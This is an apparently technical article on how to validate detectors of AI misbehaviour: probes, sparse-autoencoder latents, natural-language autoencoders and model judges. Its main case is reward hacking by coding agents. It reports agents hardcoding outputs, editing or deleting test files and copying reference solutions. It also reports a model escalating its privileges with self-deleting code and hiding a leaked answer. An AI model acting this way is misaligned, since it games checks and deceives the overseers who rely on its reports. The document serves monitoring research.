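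Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because their tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The results differ greatly between the two groups.

| Agent | Problems | Hardcoded answers | Heuristic | Changed test file | Deleted test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 145 unambiguous | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 9 ambiguous | 44.4% | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
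| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 145 unambiguous | 2.1% | 20.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 ambiguous | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 unambiguous | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 ambiguous | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The definition of reward hacking matters more here than the accuracy of any check. Gabor and colleagues do not count heuristics as reward hacking, so Claude's rate on unambiguous problems is 2.1%, but it would be 22.8% if they did. The reviewers examined only 27 problems, so many of the heuristic labels probably come from a model judge alone.

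The withheld tests produced both false positives and false negatives. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's other heuristics passed every test. Some of Claude's attempts to hardcode answers failed even the visible tests, so a study that examined only solutions that passed those tests would have missed them.

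Checks for edited files also need interpretation. Gemini deleted the test script in several runs, but only after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues suspect that it had learned to clean up after itself, and they label the deletions misaligned behaviour but not reward hacks. In another run, Gemini changed the test script, removing its time limit among other edits, and submitted a solution that was correct under the original script. Gabor and colleagues call this a reward hack. It would not count as one under the rule used in the multi-agent study, because the solution would pass a strict evaluator.

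The model judges did best. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, but nearly all of these errors were debatable. In total, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 known hacks in the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. Contest problems are probably an easy case. Gabor and colleagues note that another study found model judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where agents work in larger codebases.

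The word "known" matters because the researchers had too many submissions to review by hand. They spot-checked some of the submissions that nothing had flagged and assumed the rest were clean. They acknowledge that this makes their hacking rates lower bounds. It also exposes their miss rates to verification bias, since a hack that every check missed would count as a legitimate solution, and a probe that flagged it would be marked wrong.

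### What label errors do to a detector's scores

When real failures are rare, a small share of wrong labels among the benign cases can badly distort a detector's test results. METR expects 6% of MALT's 8,229 presumed benign runs to be mislabelled, which is about 494 runs, compared with 103 confirmed natural reward hacks. In the worst case, all 494 are reward hacks too, and a perfect detector, which flags every hack and nothing else, would appear to have 494 false positives.

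| | Labelled as reward hack | Presumed benign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 103 | 494 |
| Detector does not flag it | 0 | 7,735 |
| Total | 103 | 8,229 |

All 597 flags are correct, but 494 of them (83%) look like false alarms. The measured sensitivity is 103/103, or 100%, and the measured false-positive rate is 494/8,229, or 6%.

A worse detector that flagged the 103 known hacks and none of the other 494 would look perfect on these labels, but its true sensitivity would be 103/597, or 17%. A probe that had only learned the vocabulary of METR's keyword search could produce this result.

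A strict threshold makes the problem worse. A false-positive limit of 1% allows only 82 flags among the presumed benign runs. Suppose the perfect detector scores every hack above every truly benign run, and the mislabelled hacks score much like the known ones. To stay within the limit, the validator has to raise the threshold until the measured sensitivity, the share of known hacks flagged, falls to about 17%. The measured AUROC is still about 0.97.

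The distortion is probably smaller, because METR's 6% covers every behaviour in MALT, including giving up early. If only a tenth of the mislabelled runs were reward hacks, the perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but about a third of its flags would still look wrong.

METR avoids the problem by reporting its monitors' results only on runs that a person has reviewed, which leaves 1,014 benign runs. Keeping the larger set and having people recheck only the presumed benign runs that the detector flags can only improve the detector's measured performance. Each correction turns a false alarm into a correct detection, while the hacks the detector missed keep their benign labels. Epidemiologists call this kind of selective rechecking discrepant analysis. A fair recheck also includes a random sample of the unflagged runs, and the reviewers should not know which runs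 the detector flagged.

### A labelling procedure

The first step is to write criteria that cover behaviour, outcome and intent separately and specify which of the three is the reference label. The criteria should also include rules for borderline cases, set before anyone sees the detector's scores.

| Question for the criteria | Example |
|---|---|
| Does a failed attempt count? | The agent hardcodes some answers but still fails the visible tests |
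| Does tampering count if it made no difference? | The agent edits the test script, but its solution is correct |
| Does a partial solution count? | The program returns 0 for every large input |
| Does changing a faulty test count? | The original test rejects a valid answer |
| Does disclosure change the label? | A comment in the code admits that the results are made up |

Raters should try out the criteria on transcripts that will not be in the test, revise the criteria, and then stop changing them. Two people should then label every test case without seeing each other's labels, the detector's score or how the case was found. It also helps if they label behaviour and outcome from the actions and test results before they read the chain of thought, because a confession there may draw their attention to a hack they would have missed in a run without one.

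Annotators are less independent when they start from the same draft labels. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of how coding agents fail, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed each transcript and settled the labels. This saved labour on more than 63,000 steps, and agreement between the two people was high, but some of that agreement may reflect the shared draft. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) instead used three software engineers, who annotated generated transcripts independently. They rejected more samples in the more subjective categories of hack.

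The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their overall rate of "failure" labels but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

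Suppose two raters label 100 transcripts. They agree that 45 are failures and 45 are benign, so they agree on 90%. Of the other 10, each rater labels a different 5 as failures. Each rater therefore labels half the transcripts as failures, so the agreement expected by chance is P_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Now suppose that failures are rare. The raters agree on 2 failures and 88 benign cases, and again disagree on 10. They still agree on 90%, but each now calls only 7% of the transcripts failures. P_e rises to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, and kappa falls to 0.23. Kappa can fall even further in practice. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation, but slightly below zero on two much rarer kinds.

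The low figure partly reflects real disagreement. In the second example, the raters agreed on only 2 of the 12 transcripts that either of them called a failure. Because sensitivity depends on those labels, a report should give the full table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa. Raters can also label a sample with a higher share of likely failures than usual, as long as the validator records how the sample was drawn.

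Annotators tend to agree less about why something happened than about what happened. In *TraceML* (2026), two language models annotated changes to machine-learning code. Their kappa was 0.801 for a coarse label of the code's state and 0.611 for the intent of the change, or 0.724 if unreadable outputs are excluded instead of counted as disagreements. "Intent" here means only the purpose of an edit, and agreement on whether a model meant to deceive someone could well be lower.

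High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because raters can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to get firmer evidence. Each shortcut raises an agent's score on public test data but is absent from a hidden set, so a large gap between the two scores suggests cheating. The gap was much larger in runs that model judges had labelled as reward hacking. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so the paper treats this result as a check on coherence, not as independent confirmation. Such evidence can independently check the raters' labels only if the raters haven't seen it.

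Agreement can also vary by task. The two judges in BAITBENCH agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, with a kappa of 0.872, but on one task kappa was only 0.52. The labels in that task were random, so no legitimate method could beat 50% accuracy on fresh data. Agents often read the test labels while choosing a model, and the judges had to decide whether the final solution used them. One judge found hacking in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0%.

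Raters need an "unclear" category for cases that the criteria do not settle. A third person can correct simple oversights, but forcing a verdict on an ambiguous case hides the uncertainty. The validator should then calculate the results twice, counting every unclear case first as a failure and then as benign.

Suppose the raters label 40 transcripts as failures, 140 as benign and 20 as unclear, and the detector flags 32 of the failures, 7 of the benign transcripts and 10 of the unclear ones.

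| Treatment of the unclear cases | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 32/40 = 80% | 7/140 = 5% |
| Counted as failures | 42/60 = 70% | 7/140 = 5% |
| Counted as benign | 32/40 = 80% | 17/160 = 11% |

Leaving out the cases that confuse human raters makes the detector look best here, and often will elsewhere, because those cases are likely to confuse the detector too. The choice matters less in some studies. Prasad and colleagues found hacking in 57.1% of runs, and in 57.9% when they kept only the runs on which both judges agreed. But when they dropped the disputed task, the rate rose to 77.5%, because hacking was much less common in that task than in the other two.

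## Testing a detector without using knowledge gained from the failure

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and where in the transcript it happened. If they then search the activations for a latent that fits, they will almost certainly find one, because a dictionary of millions of latents offers so many candidates. The latent may help explain the incident, but finding it does not measure the detector's sensitivity, because someone monitoring the model beforehand would not have known which latent to watch.

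### How many latents fit by luck

Suppose an auditor has transcripts of five failures and five benign cases. The auditor scores every latent on each transcript, for instance by its highest activation on any token, and looks for latents that score higher on every failure than on any benign case.

A latent unrelated to the failure can pass this test by luck. Any five of the ten transcripts are equally likely to get its top five scores. There are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose five transcripts from ten, and only one is the set of failures, so the probability of passing is 1/252. In a dictionary of 2 million latents, the size that OpenAI's researchers typically use, about 7,900 would pass even if all of them were unrelated to the failure.

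| Failures | Benign cases | Chance that one unrelated latent ranks all failures first | Expected number among 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 252 | 7,900 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 11 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 in 155,117,520 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 in 3,478,761 | 0.6 |

Benign cases are usually much easier to collect than failures, and the last row shows how much they can make up for having few failures.

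The calculation assumes continuous scores, so no two transcripts tie. Real latents are inactive on most tokens and may be inactive throughout a transcript, which produces many ties at zero. Ties can only lower the number of latents that strictly separate the two groups. About 4,900 latents would still separate five failures from five benign cases if each latent were active in a random half of transcripts, and about 13 would if each were active in a random tenth.

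The expected number is the same whether or not the latents are independent, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. But the actual number is less predictable when the latents are related. With ten cases of each kind, most searches might find nothing, while a few find a hundred near-identical latents.

A more serious assumption is that the benign transcripts resemble the failures in every other respect. If all the failures are long Python sessions and the benign cases are short chats, latents for Python, error messages and long contexts will separate the two groups perfectly. Adding more cases of the same two kinds will not get rid of these latents.

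Of the latents that separate the cases, investigators report only those whose descriptions fit the failure, but some latents will pass this filter by chance. Suppose that a dictionary has 2 million latents and that 1 in 1,000, or 2,000 in total, have descriptions related to hiding something. On any given transcript, up to 1% of these, or about 20, will be more active than they are on 99% of ordinary transcripts. An investigator who reads a single transcript after an incident can therefore expect to find several unusually active concealment latents even if the model concealed nothing.

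Each further choice adds candidate scores. An auditor who has a dictionary for each of four layers and tries two pooling rules searches 16 million scores. With ten failures and ten benign cases, the expected number of scores that pass by chance rises from 11 to 87.

A latent found through such a search can still be tested properly on other cases. If the auditor uses five failures and five benign cases to choose one latent, then scores only that latent on five new failures and five new benign cases, the chance of a perfect result by luck is again 1/252, or 0.4%. Because only one latent is tested this time, other latents don't add more chances of a lucky result.

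### Routine monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using latents both for routine monitoring of reinforcement learning transcripts and for analyzing sessions in which the model had misbehaved.

Anthropic specified in advance which concepts to monitor, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness (recognising that one is being tested) and distress. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, which Anthropic used to identify the matching latents. It then sampled transcripts periodically, recorded each latent's highest activation, and flagged the transcript if this fell in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception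 or writing fiction. Staff read the most concerning of the rest.

In one flagged episode, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as the model found a way to run shell commands in a task meant for a web browser. In a third, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this workaround. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the third episode was a failure.

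This design avoids most of the problems of hindsight because Anthropic chose the concepts first, set the threshold using a calibration set, and used the latents to find transcripts that nobody had singled out. Anthropic also never used the latents' activations as a direct training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to misbehave without activating them. However, Anthropic added latents to the original list that it had noticed while studying individual transcripts, and it does not report which flags came from the original list.

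The monitoring's miss rate is also unknown. Staff read flagged transcripts, but estimating the miss rate would require reading a random sample of unflagged ones too. Anthropic also doesn't report how many latents it monitored or what share of the flags were correct. The number of latents matters because each one flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. Fifty unrelated latents would together flag about 39% of them, leaving most of the screening to the Claude filter. The episodes show that monitoring latents can find misbehaviour, which is all that Anthropic claims they show.

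### The analysis of known cover-ups

The best-known white-box results (those based on the model's internals) for Mythos Preview come from two internal coding sessions with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It injected code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it wrote and ran the code.

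In the other session, the model had been told not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but it ran too broad a search and the results included the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at this point.

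Anthropic concludes that these versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive. The second session offers some support, because no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search. This suggests that the latents weren't active throughout, and that the search was an accident. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into short English descriptions. One of the descriptions for the first session described the model's action as a cleanup to avoid detection.

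The analysis is a weak test of a detector, though. The investigators started from transcripts they knew to be cover-ups, and Anthropic does not report choosing the latents beforehand or scoring them on similar sessions without a cover-up. Many different latents could also have counted as a hit, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a miss. For the second session alone, Anthropic reports latents for cheating, privileged information, a "point of no return", theft rationalisation and "just following orders".

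Much of the misbehavior was also visible in the text. The model called its own exploit "sneaky", and in the second session it reasoned openly about how its answer would look. A latent that merely responds to such language would have been active in both sessions, and a monitor that reads text might also have caught the misbehavior.

Anthropic may have been able to run a fairer test. Its routine monitoring also used a latent described as "strategic manipulation". If this was the same latent, and if it was on the list before anyone examined the cover-ups, Anthropic could have checked whether its activation exceeded the existing threshold in these two sessions. That would have been a real measurement, though of only two cases. The false-positive rate would still matter, because Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. A latent that flags 1% of transcripts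 would raise at least 10,000 flags for every cover-up.

Anthropic's study of destructive actions has better controls. Its researchers compared the model's activations just before a destructive action with those just before a benign response in otherwise similar transcripts. They examined directions they expected to be relevant, including those for emotions and character traits. Positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" were on average more active before destructive actions, and negative emotions were less active. Anthropic calls the effect of positive emotions somewhat unexpected. An investigator who read a single transcript and looked for anger or malice might have reported the wrong emotions.

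The researchers also steered the model, adding these directions to its activations to change its behaviour. Steering can show that a latent affects behaviour, which a correlation cannot, but it doesn't show how many failures the latent would catch. The results can also be surprising. In a session where the model was searching for login credentials, amplifying a latent for unsafe and risky code made the model search less, often because it refused to continue.

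Hindsight can also affect which tool investigators believe. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspected that its SAEs were too limited. This may well be right, but in a validation, investigators need to decide how to handle such disagreements before they see the results. Otherwise they can believe whichever tool detected the failure, and the combination of tools will hardly ever appear to miss one.

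### Natural-language autoencoders

The verbaliser is half of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs in detail. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and reconstructs it, but the compressed form is text. One language model, the verbaliser, turns the activation h into an explanation, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the explanation into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so explanations that preserve more of the activation receive more reward. The NLAs in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

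This objective does not require the explanations to be true, and they often contain false details, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme or recur across several tokens. But the researchers could directly check only claims about the input text, not the claims about the model's thinking that an auditor usually cares about.

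Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. Mentions of the language the model would switch to appeared early and often, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

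The training data is strong evidence for an explanation of the failure because the researchers found it independently of the activations, but it is little evidence about detection. They chose all five transcripts because the language had switched and report none without a switch, so there is no miss rate or false-positive rate.

In a second case from the same audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Some explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers inferred that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own result. If the researchers had already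 suspected the model of lying, they could easily have read the same explanations as evidence of a lie.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a proper test when they measured evaluation awareness. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the transcript if a model judge found evaluation awareness in any of the explanations. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 186 explanations and agreed with it on 97%. As controls, they used transcripts from real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 test sets, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model had never mentioned being tested.

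This gives a rough false-positive rate but no estimate of sensitivity, because nobody knows in which transcripts the model believed it was being tested. The researchers instead checked that the measure moved in the expected direction when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model. They claim only that it works as a relative measure.

They also found one clear shortfall in a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. The model openly mentioned the test in more transcripts than the NLA marked as aware. One reason is that the NLA was applied to only a sample of tokens. If the relevant passage makes up 2% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). But even the explanations of tokens next to the open mention often gave no sign of awareness, so sampling more tokens might not be enough. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens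 to write, so the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how easily knowledge of a failure can enter a test. An AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, the investigator could identify the motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. To blind the investigator, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the misaligned model. They also adjusted the grading rules on 22 reports, then froze the rules before grading all the runs.

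However, they placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a latent for the biases. NLAs at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned individual biases but did not mention the scoring system. Anthropic used the same two-thirds depth for the NLAs on Opus 4.6 and for its SAE on Mythos Preview. An auditor who knew nothing about the hidden motive might well have chosen that depth and missed the motive.

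### Monitoring every transcript

Anthropic extended the monitoring for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, according to their June 2026 system card. It trained probes for concerns chosen in advance, including dishonesty, reward hacking and emotions, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training (the training after a model's initial training on text). As before, Claude filtered the highest-scoring transcripts and staff read the most concerning. An AI investigator then applied an NLA to concerning transcripts to look for differences between the model's activations and its stated reasoning.

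The probes scored every transcript from that period instead of a sample, which removes one source of doubt. The miss rate is still unknown, because people looked mainly at the top-ranked transcripts. Anthropic may have had the data for a partial estimate. The investigator also received misaligned transcripts found by other methods, and the share of these that the probes ranked highly would estimate the probes' sensitivity on cases they had not selected. Anthropic does not report this share.

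In one flagged transcript, a coding agent had found the reference solution in its repository's history and matched its work to it. Anthropic treats this as reward hacking, but the probe that flagged it was one for "feeling bored". This mismatch doesn't matter when staff are using probes to find problems, but it does in a validation, because if a flag from any probe counts as a detection, each additional probe raises the measured sensitivity by chance. The false-positive rate must then also count flags from any probe.

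The card also compares coding environments where the model was at high risk of exploiting an AI grader with those where the risk was low. Anthropic used an NLA to measure how often the model's activations reflected awareness of being graded. Such awareness was much more common in the high-risk group, and a separate set of probes gave similar results. But Claude made the final judgement on each transcript and was given a summary of the training environment, so it could have inferred which group the transcript belonged to. A blinded judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

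Using Claude at so many stages could also bias which transcripts the filter keeps. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another card in the series, points out that when the evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If Claude tends to judge a certain kind of cheating reasonable, the filter may discard the transcripts in which a Claude model cheated that way.

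### How to run the test

A validator should begin by fixing the detector's specification in a dated document, before anyone who helped build the detector has seen the test cases. The document should include the list of concepts, the probe weights or latents, the layer, the pooling rule and the threshold. It should also state which detector is supposed to catch which kind of failure, and give the instructions for any model that filters the detector's flags. Depositing the document with someone outside the team makes the date easier to trust.

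Before freezing a detector, its builders can use general knowledge about failures, such as the fact that coding agents tamper with tests, since anyone deploying a detector today knows this too. They cannot use the transcripts it will be tested on, or choose a latent because it was active in one of them. If they have already done so, they can freeze the detector and test it on failures discovered later. A detector chosen with OpenAI's latent-attribution method, which compares good and bad completions to find the latents behind a behaviour, also needs to be frozen and tested on later failures.

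The threshold should come from ordinary transcripts that are not in the test set but resemble the traffic the detector will monitor.

Next, the validator mixes the failures with benign cases of similar length from the same model, on the same or similar tasks. Some of the benign cases should be difficult, such as an agent that finds a loophole and reports it, or a user who asks for help designing a test for cheating. Anthropic's pipeline had to discard many transcripts in which the model only read about a concept, and the two false flags in the NLA study were similar.

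Resampling can supply very close matches. For its study of destructive actions, Anthropic cut real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue each one several times. When only some of a transcript's continuations are destructive, the continuations form a matched set with the same user, task and history. But they all belong to one incident, so they should not count as separate failures. Their activations are also identical up to the cut, so they can only test what the detector picks up afterwards, not whether it would have given an earlier warning.

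The person who runs the detector and anyone who interprets its output should not know which cases are failures. This is essential for SAE audits and NLAs, whose output needs interpretation, but mostly a precaution for a frozen probe, which produces a number. In a simple version of the test, a reader sees the latents or explanations from five failures and five benign cases, in random order, and tries to pick out the five failures. A reader who guesses has a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right.

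The first reader might still get a correct answer from the transcript's text alone, because NLA explanations sometimes quote it. A second reader should therefore attempt the same task with only the transcripts. The detector adds something beyond the transcripts if the first reader, or a reader given both the explanations and the transcripts, does better than the second reader.

Finally, the report should include every detector tried on the test cases, including abandoned ones. If a team tries 20 detectors that are unrelated to the failure on five failures and five benign cases, the chance that at least one separates them perfectly can be as high as 20/252, or 8%. A reader who sees only the successful detector will think the chance of getting that result by luck was 0.4%. Even if the team tried only one detector, a perfect score on five failures leaves a wide confidence interval, which is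 calculated in a later section.

### Replaying the transcripts

Most developers do not store activations, so a validator usually has to obtain them by replay, in which the model processes the recorded tokens without generating them again. A language model's weights and the tokens in its context determine its activations, so the replayed activations will match the original ones apart from small rounding differences.

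| What replay needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights of the version that wrote the transcript | Later training can change what a latent or probe direction does |
| Every token in the context, including the system prompt, private reasoning and the markers between turns | Later activations depend on the missing tokens |
| Tool outputs exactly as the model received them | A tool that is run again may return something different |
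| A record of where the software shortened or summarised the context | The validator may replay text that the model could no longer see |
| The detector's original layer, token positions and numerical settings | Scores may shift relative to the frozen threshold |

Differences between versions matter even within one training run. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during post-training. It trained its SAE on one version and ran its analyses on several others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, though the team did not study this carefully. If only a later version is available, the validator can at least compare the detector's scores on ordinary transcripts from the two versions, provided somebody saved the original's scores.

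Some detectors rely on the markers between turns. When looking for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied its verbaliser to the colon after the label that opens the model's turn, because the model often stores information about its upcoming response there. A transcript copied from a chat window would not contain this token.

When the original weights are unavailable, a different model can read the transcript, as GLM-4.7-Flash did for the Gemini transcripts in AgentDecept. The detector must then be built for the second model, since a direction in one model's activations has no meaning in another's. More importantly, the activations show how the second model represents text the first model wrote. They can reflect whatever is visible in the transcript, such as an obvious contradiction between a tool's output and the agent's report, but not knowledge or plans that only the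 first model had.

A modified Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned, from training documents about an invented research paper, that scoring systems like its own gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When it added chocolate to a recipe, the NLA's explanations described this as exploiting a known bias. Another model reading the same recipe without that training would probably have represented the chocolate only as an odd choice of ingredient, and the connection to the bias would have been lost.

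The second model may also assign low probability to text that another model wrote. If it assigns lower probability to failures than to benign cases, a probe could learn to detect low probability, and that probe might fail on the model that produced the text. The high AUROC in AgentDecept is therefore evidence that a second model can help spot false reports after the fact. It doesn't show how well a probe on Gemini's own activations would have worked while Gemini was running.

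## Reward hacking in coding agents as a test case

Reward hacks by coding agents are the easiest natural failures to turn into a test set. An agent can attempt one problem hundreds of times, so hacks are plentiful. Researchers can check a label by running the finished code against tests the agent never saw, without relying on anyone's reading of the transcript. An agent also tends to cheat in only some of its attempts at a problem, so the honest attempts can serve as controls.

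A hidden test that exposes a hack can make the detector redundant, so validation on coding agents should compare the detector with simple code checks as well as with chance. It also matters where the hacks came from, because in the main published tests researchers either invited the hacks or trained the model to commit them.

### The HackTrace dataset

The most detailed results come from *hacktrace*, which collected 173,561 trajectories of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, working on programming-contest problems. Each problem came with a file for the solution and a script of visible tests. In each of up to three turns, the model wrote code, and the software ran the tests and returned the result. In one setting, the model could rewrite the tests as well as the solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, so the model could cheat only inside its solution, for instance by recognising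 the example inputs and printing the expected outputs. *hacktrace* also used 12 hidden test cases per problem for labelling, but did not show them to the detectors.

In both prompts, the researchers told the model that its only goal was to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In the read-only prompt, they added that a program that only prints the expected outputs would count as a success. They included this because an earlier prompt without it had produced no cheating in 160 attempts. The hacks are therefore elicited failures, and one could argue that they are not failures at all, since the model did what the prompt allowed.

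GPT-5.4 read the problem, the files and the test results, and decided whether the final files showed a shortcut: tampering with the tests, hardcoding outputs, treating the visible inputs as special cases, or bypassing the evaluation in some other way. Let A be 1 if they did and 0 otherwise. Let G be 1 if the solution passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The study then defines two labels:

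attempt = A

outcome = A × G

An agent that deletes most of the test file but still fails the visible tests gets an attempt label of 1 and an outcome label of 0, and neither label measures intent.

A human annotator who did not know GPT-5.4's labels checked 305 trajectories, using a language model to help read the code, and agreed with 97% of the attempt labels. An earlier version of the labels missed many hacks because GPT-5.4 had judged only trajectories that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and only if the solution was longer than 20 characters. When the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 unjudged trajectories with editable tests, they found 104 hacks. In nearly all of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution. Judging the remaining trajectories in the affected groups added 8,413 hacks, about a quarter of the final total.

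### AUROC within each problem

Models hack far more often on some problems than on others, so a detector can achieve a high AUROC by identifying the problem rather than the hacking. Suppose a model hacks in 90 of 100 attempts at a hard problem and in 10 of 100 attempts at an easy one. A detector that gives every attempt at the hard problem the same high score, and every attempt at the easy one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled attempts. Within either problem, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance at separating hacks from honest attempts.

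The study therefore calculates the AUROC separately for each problem and averages the results:

AUROC_within = (1/P) × Σ AUROC_p

where AUROC_p is the figure for problem p, and P is the number of problems with at least one hack and one honest attempt. Of the 315 problems in the test set, 239 qualified. None of the test problems appeared in the detectors' training data.

This average shows whether a detector can recognise cheating on a given task, but not how it would perform with a single threshold across all tasks. A developer would have to use a single threshold, so the table below also gives sensitivity.

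### Activations compared with the code

The study's main activation detector runs while the model writes its final turn. For each token, it joins the activations at layers 18 and 24 into one vector and computes a linear score. It then averages the eight highest scores, a pooling rule adapted from Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini.

The researchers compared it with a classifier that uses 22 static features of the final files. A short program can extract these features without a language model. Fifteen describe changes to the test file, such as how many test cases the model removed. Seven describe the solution, such as the share of expected outputs that appear in it verbatim. The combined detector adds the static score to the scores of three activation detectors.

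| Detector | AUROC, all problems | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests | Sensitivity at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while writing | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| 22 static features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |
| Activations while re-reading the final files | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B asked whether the code cheats | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |

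These figures are strong evidence that a detector can identify this kind of hack from activations. Hacks on read-only tests usually passed while honest attempts usually failed, so a detector might have learned only to recognise code that passes. But among only the trajectories that passed the visible tests, the activation detector still had an AUROC of 0.993.

These results do not show that activations detect reward hacking better than static features of the code. The overall difference in AUROC between the two is 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.009. The researchers estimate that the remaining label errors alone could shift such differences by up to 0.006.

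The overall AUROCs are close because each detector was better in one setting. At a false-positive rate of 1%, activations caught 71% of the hacks on editable tests, while the static features caught 93%. On read-only tests, among trajectories that passed, activations caught essentially all the hacks and the static features caught 88%. A program can easily count deleted test cases, but special-casing of inputs is harder to detect because a solution can do it in many ways. The combined detector caught more hacks than either one alone, which is the study's best argument for using activations, since they catch some hacks that a simple check on the code misses.

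The static features may have had an unfair advantage on editable tests. GPT-5.4 labelled the trajectories with access to an automatic comparison of the original and final test files, and the static features include the results of the same comparison.

A bigger limitation, which favours neither detector, is that GPT-5.4 based its labels on the final files and test results, so every labelled hack is one that a capable model could spot by reading the code. A hack whose code looked innocent would probably have been labelled honest, so the study cannot show that activations reveal hacks that are not visible in the code. The study also does not compare activations with a strong code-reading model, because the only language model it tested as a monitor was Qwen3-8B. Stronger models can be very accurate on unambiguous contest problems, as GPT-4.1 was in EvilGenie.

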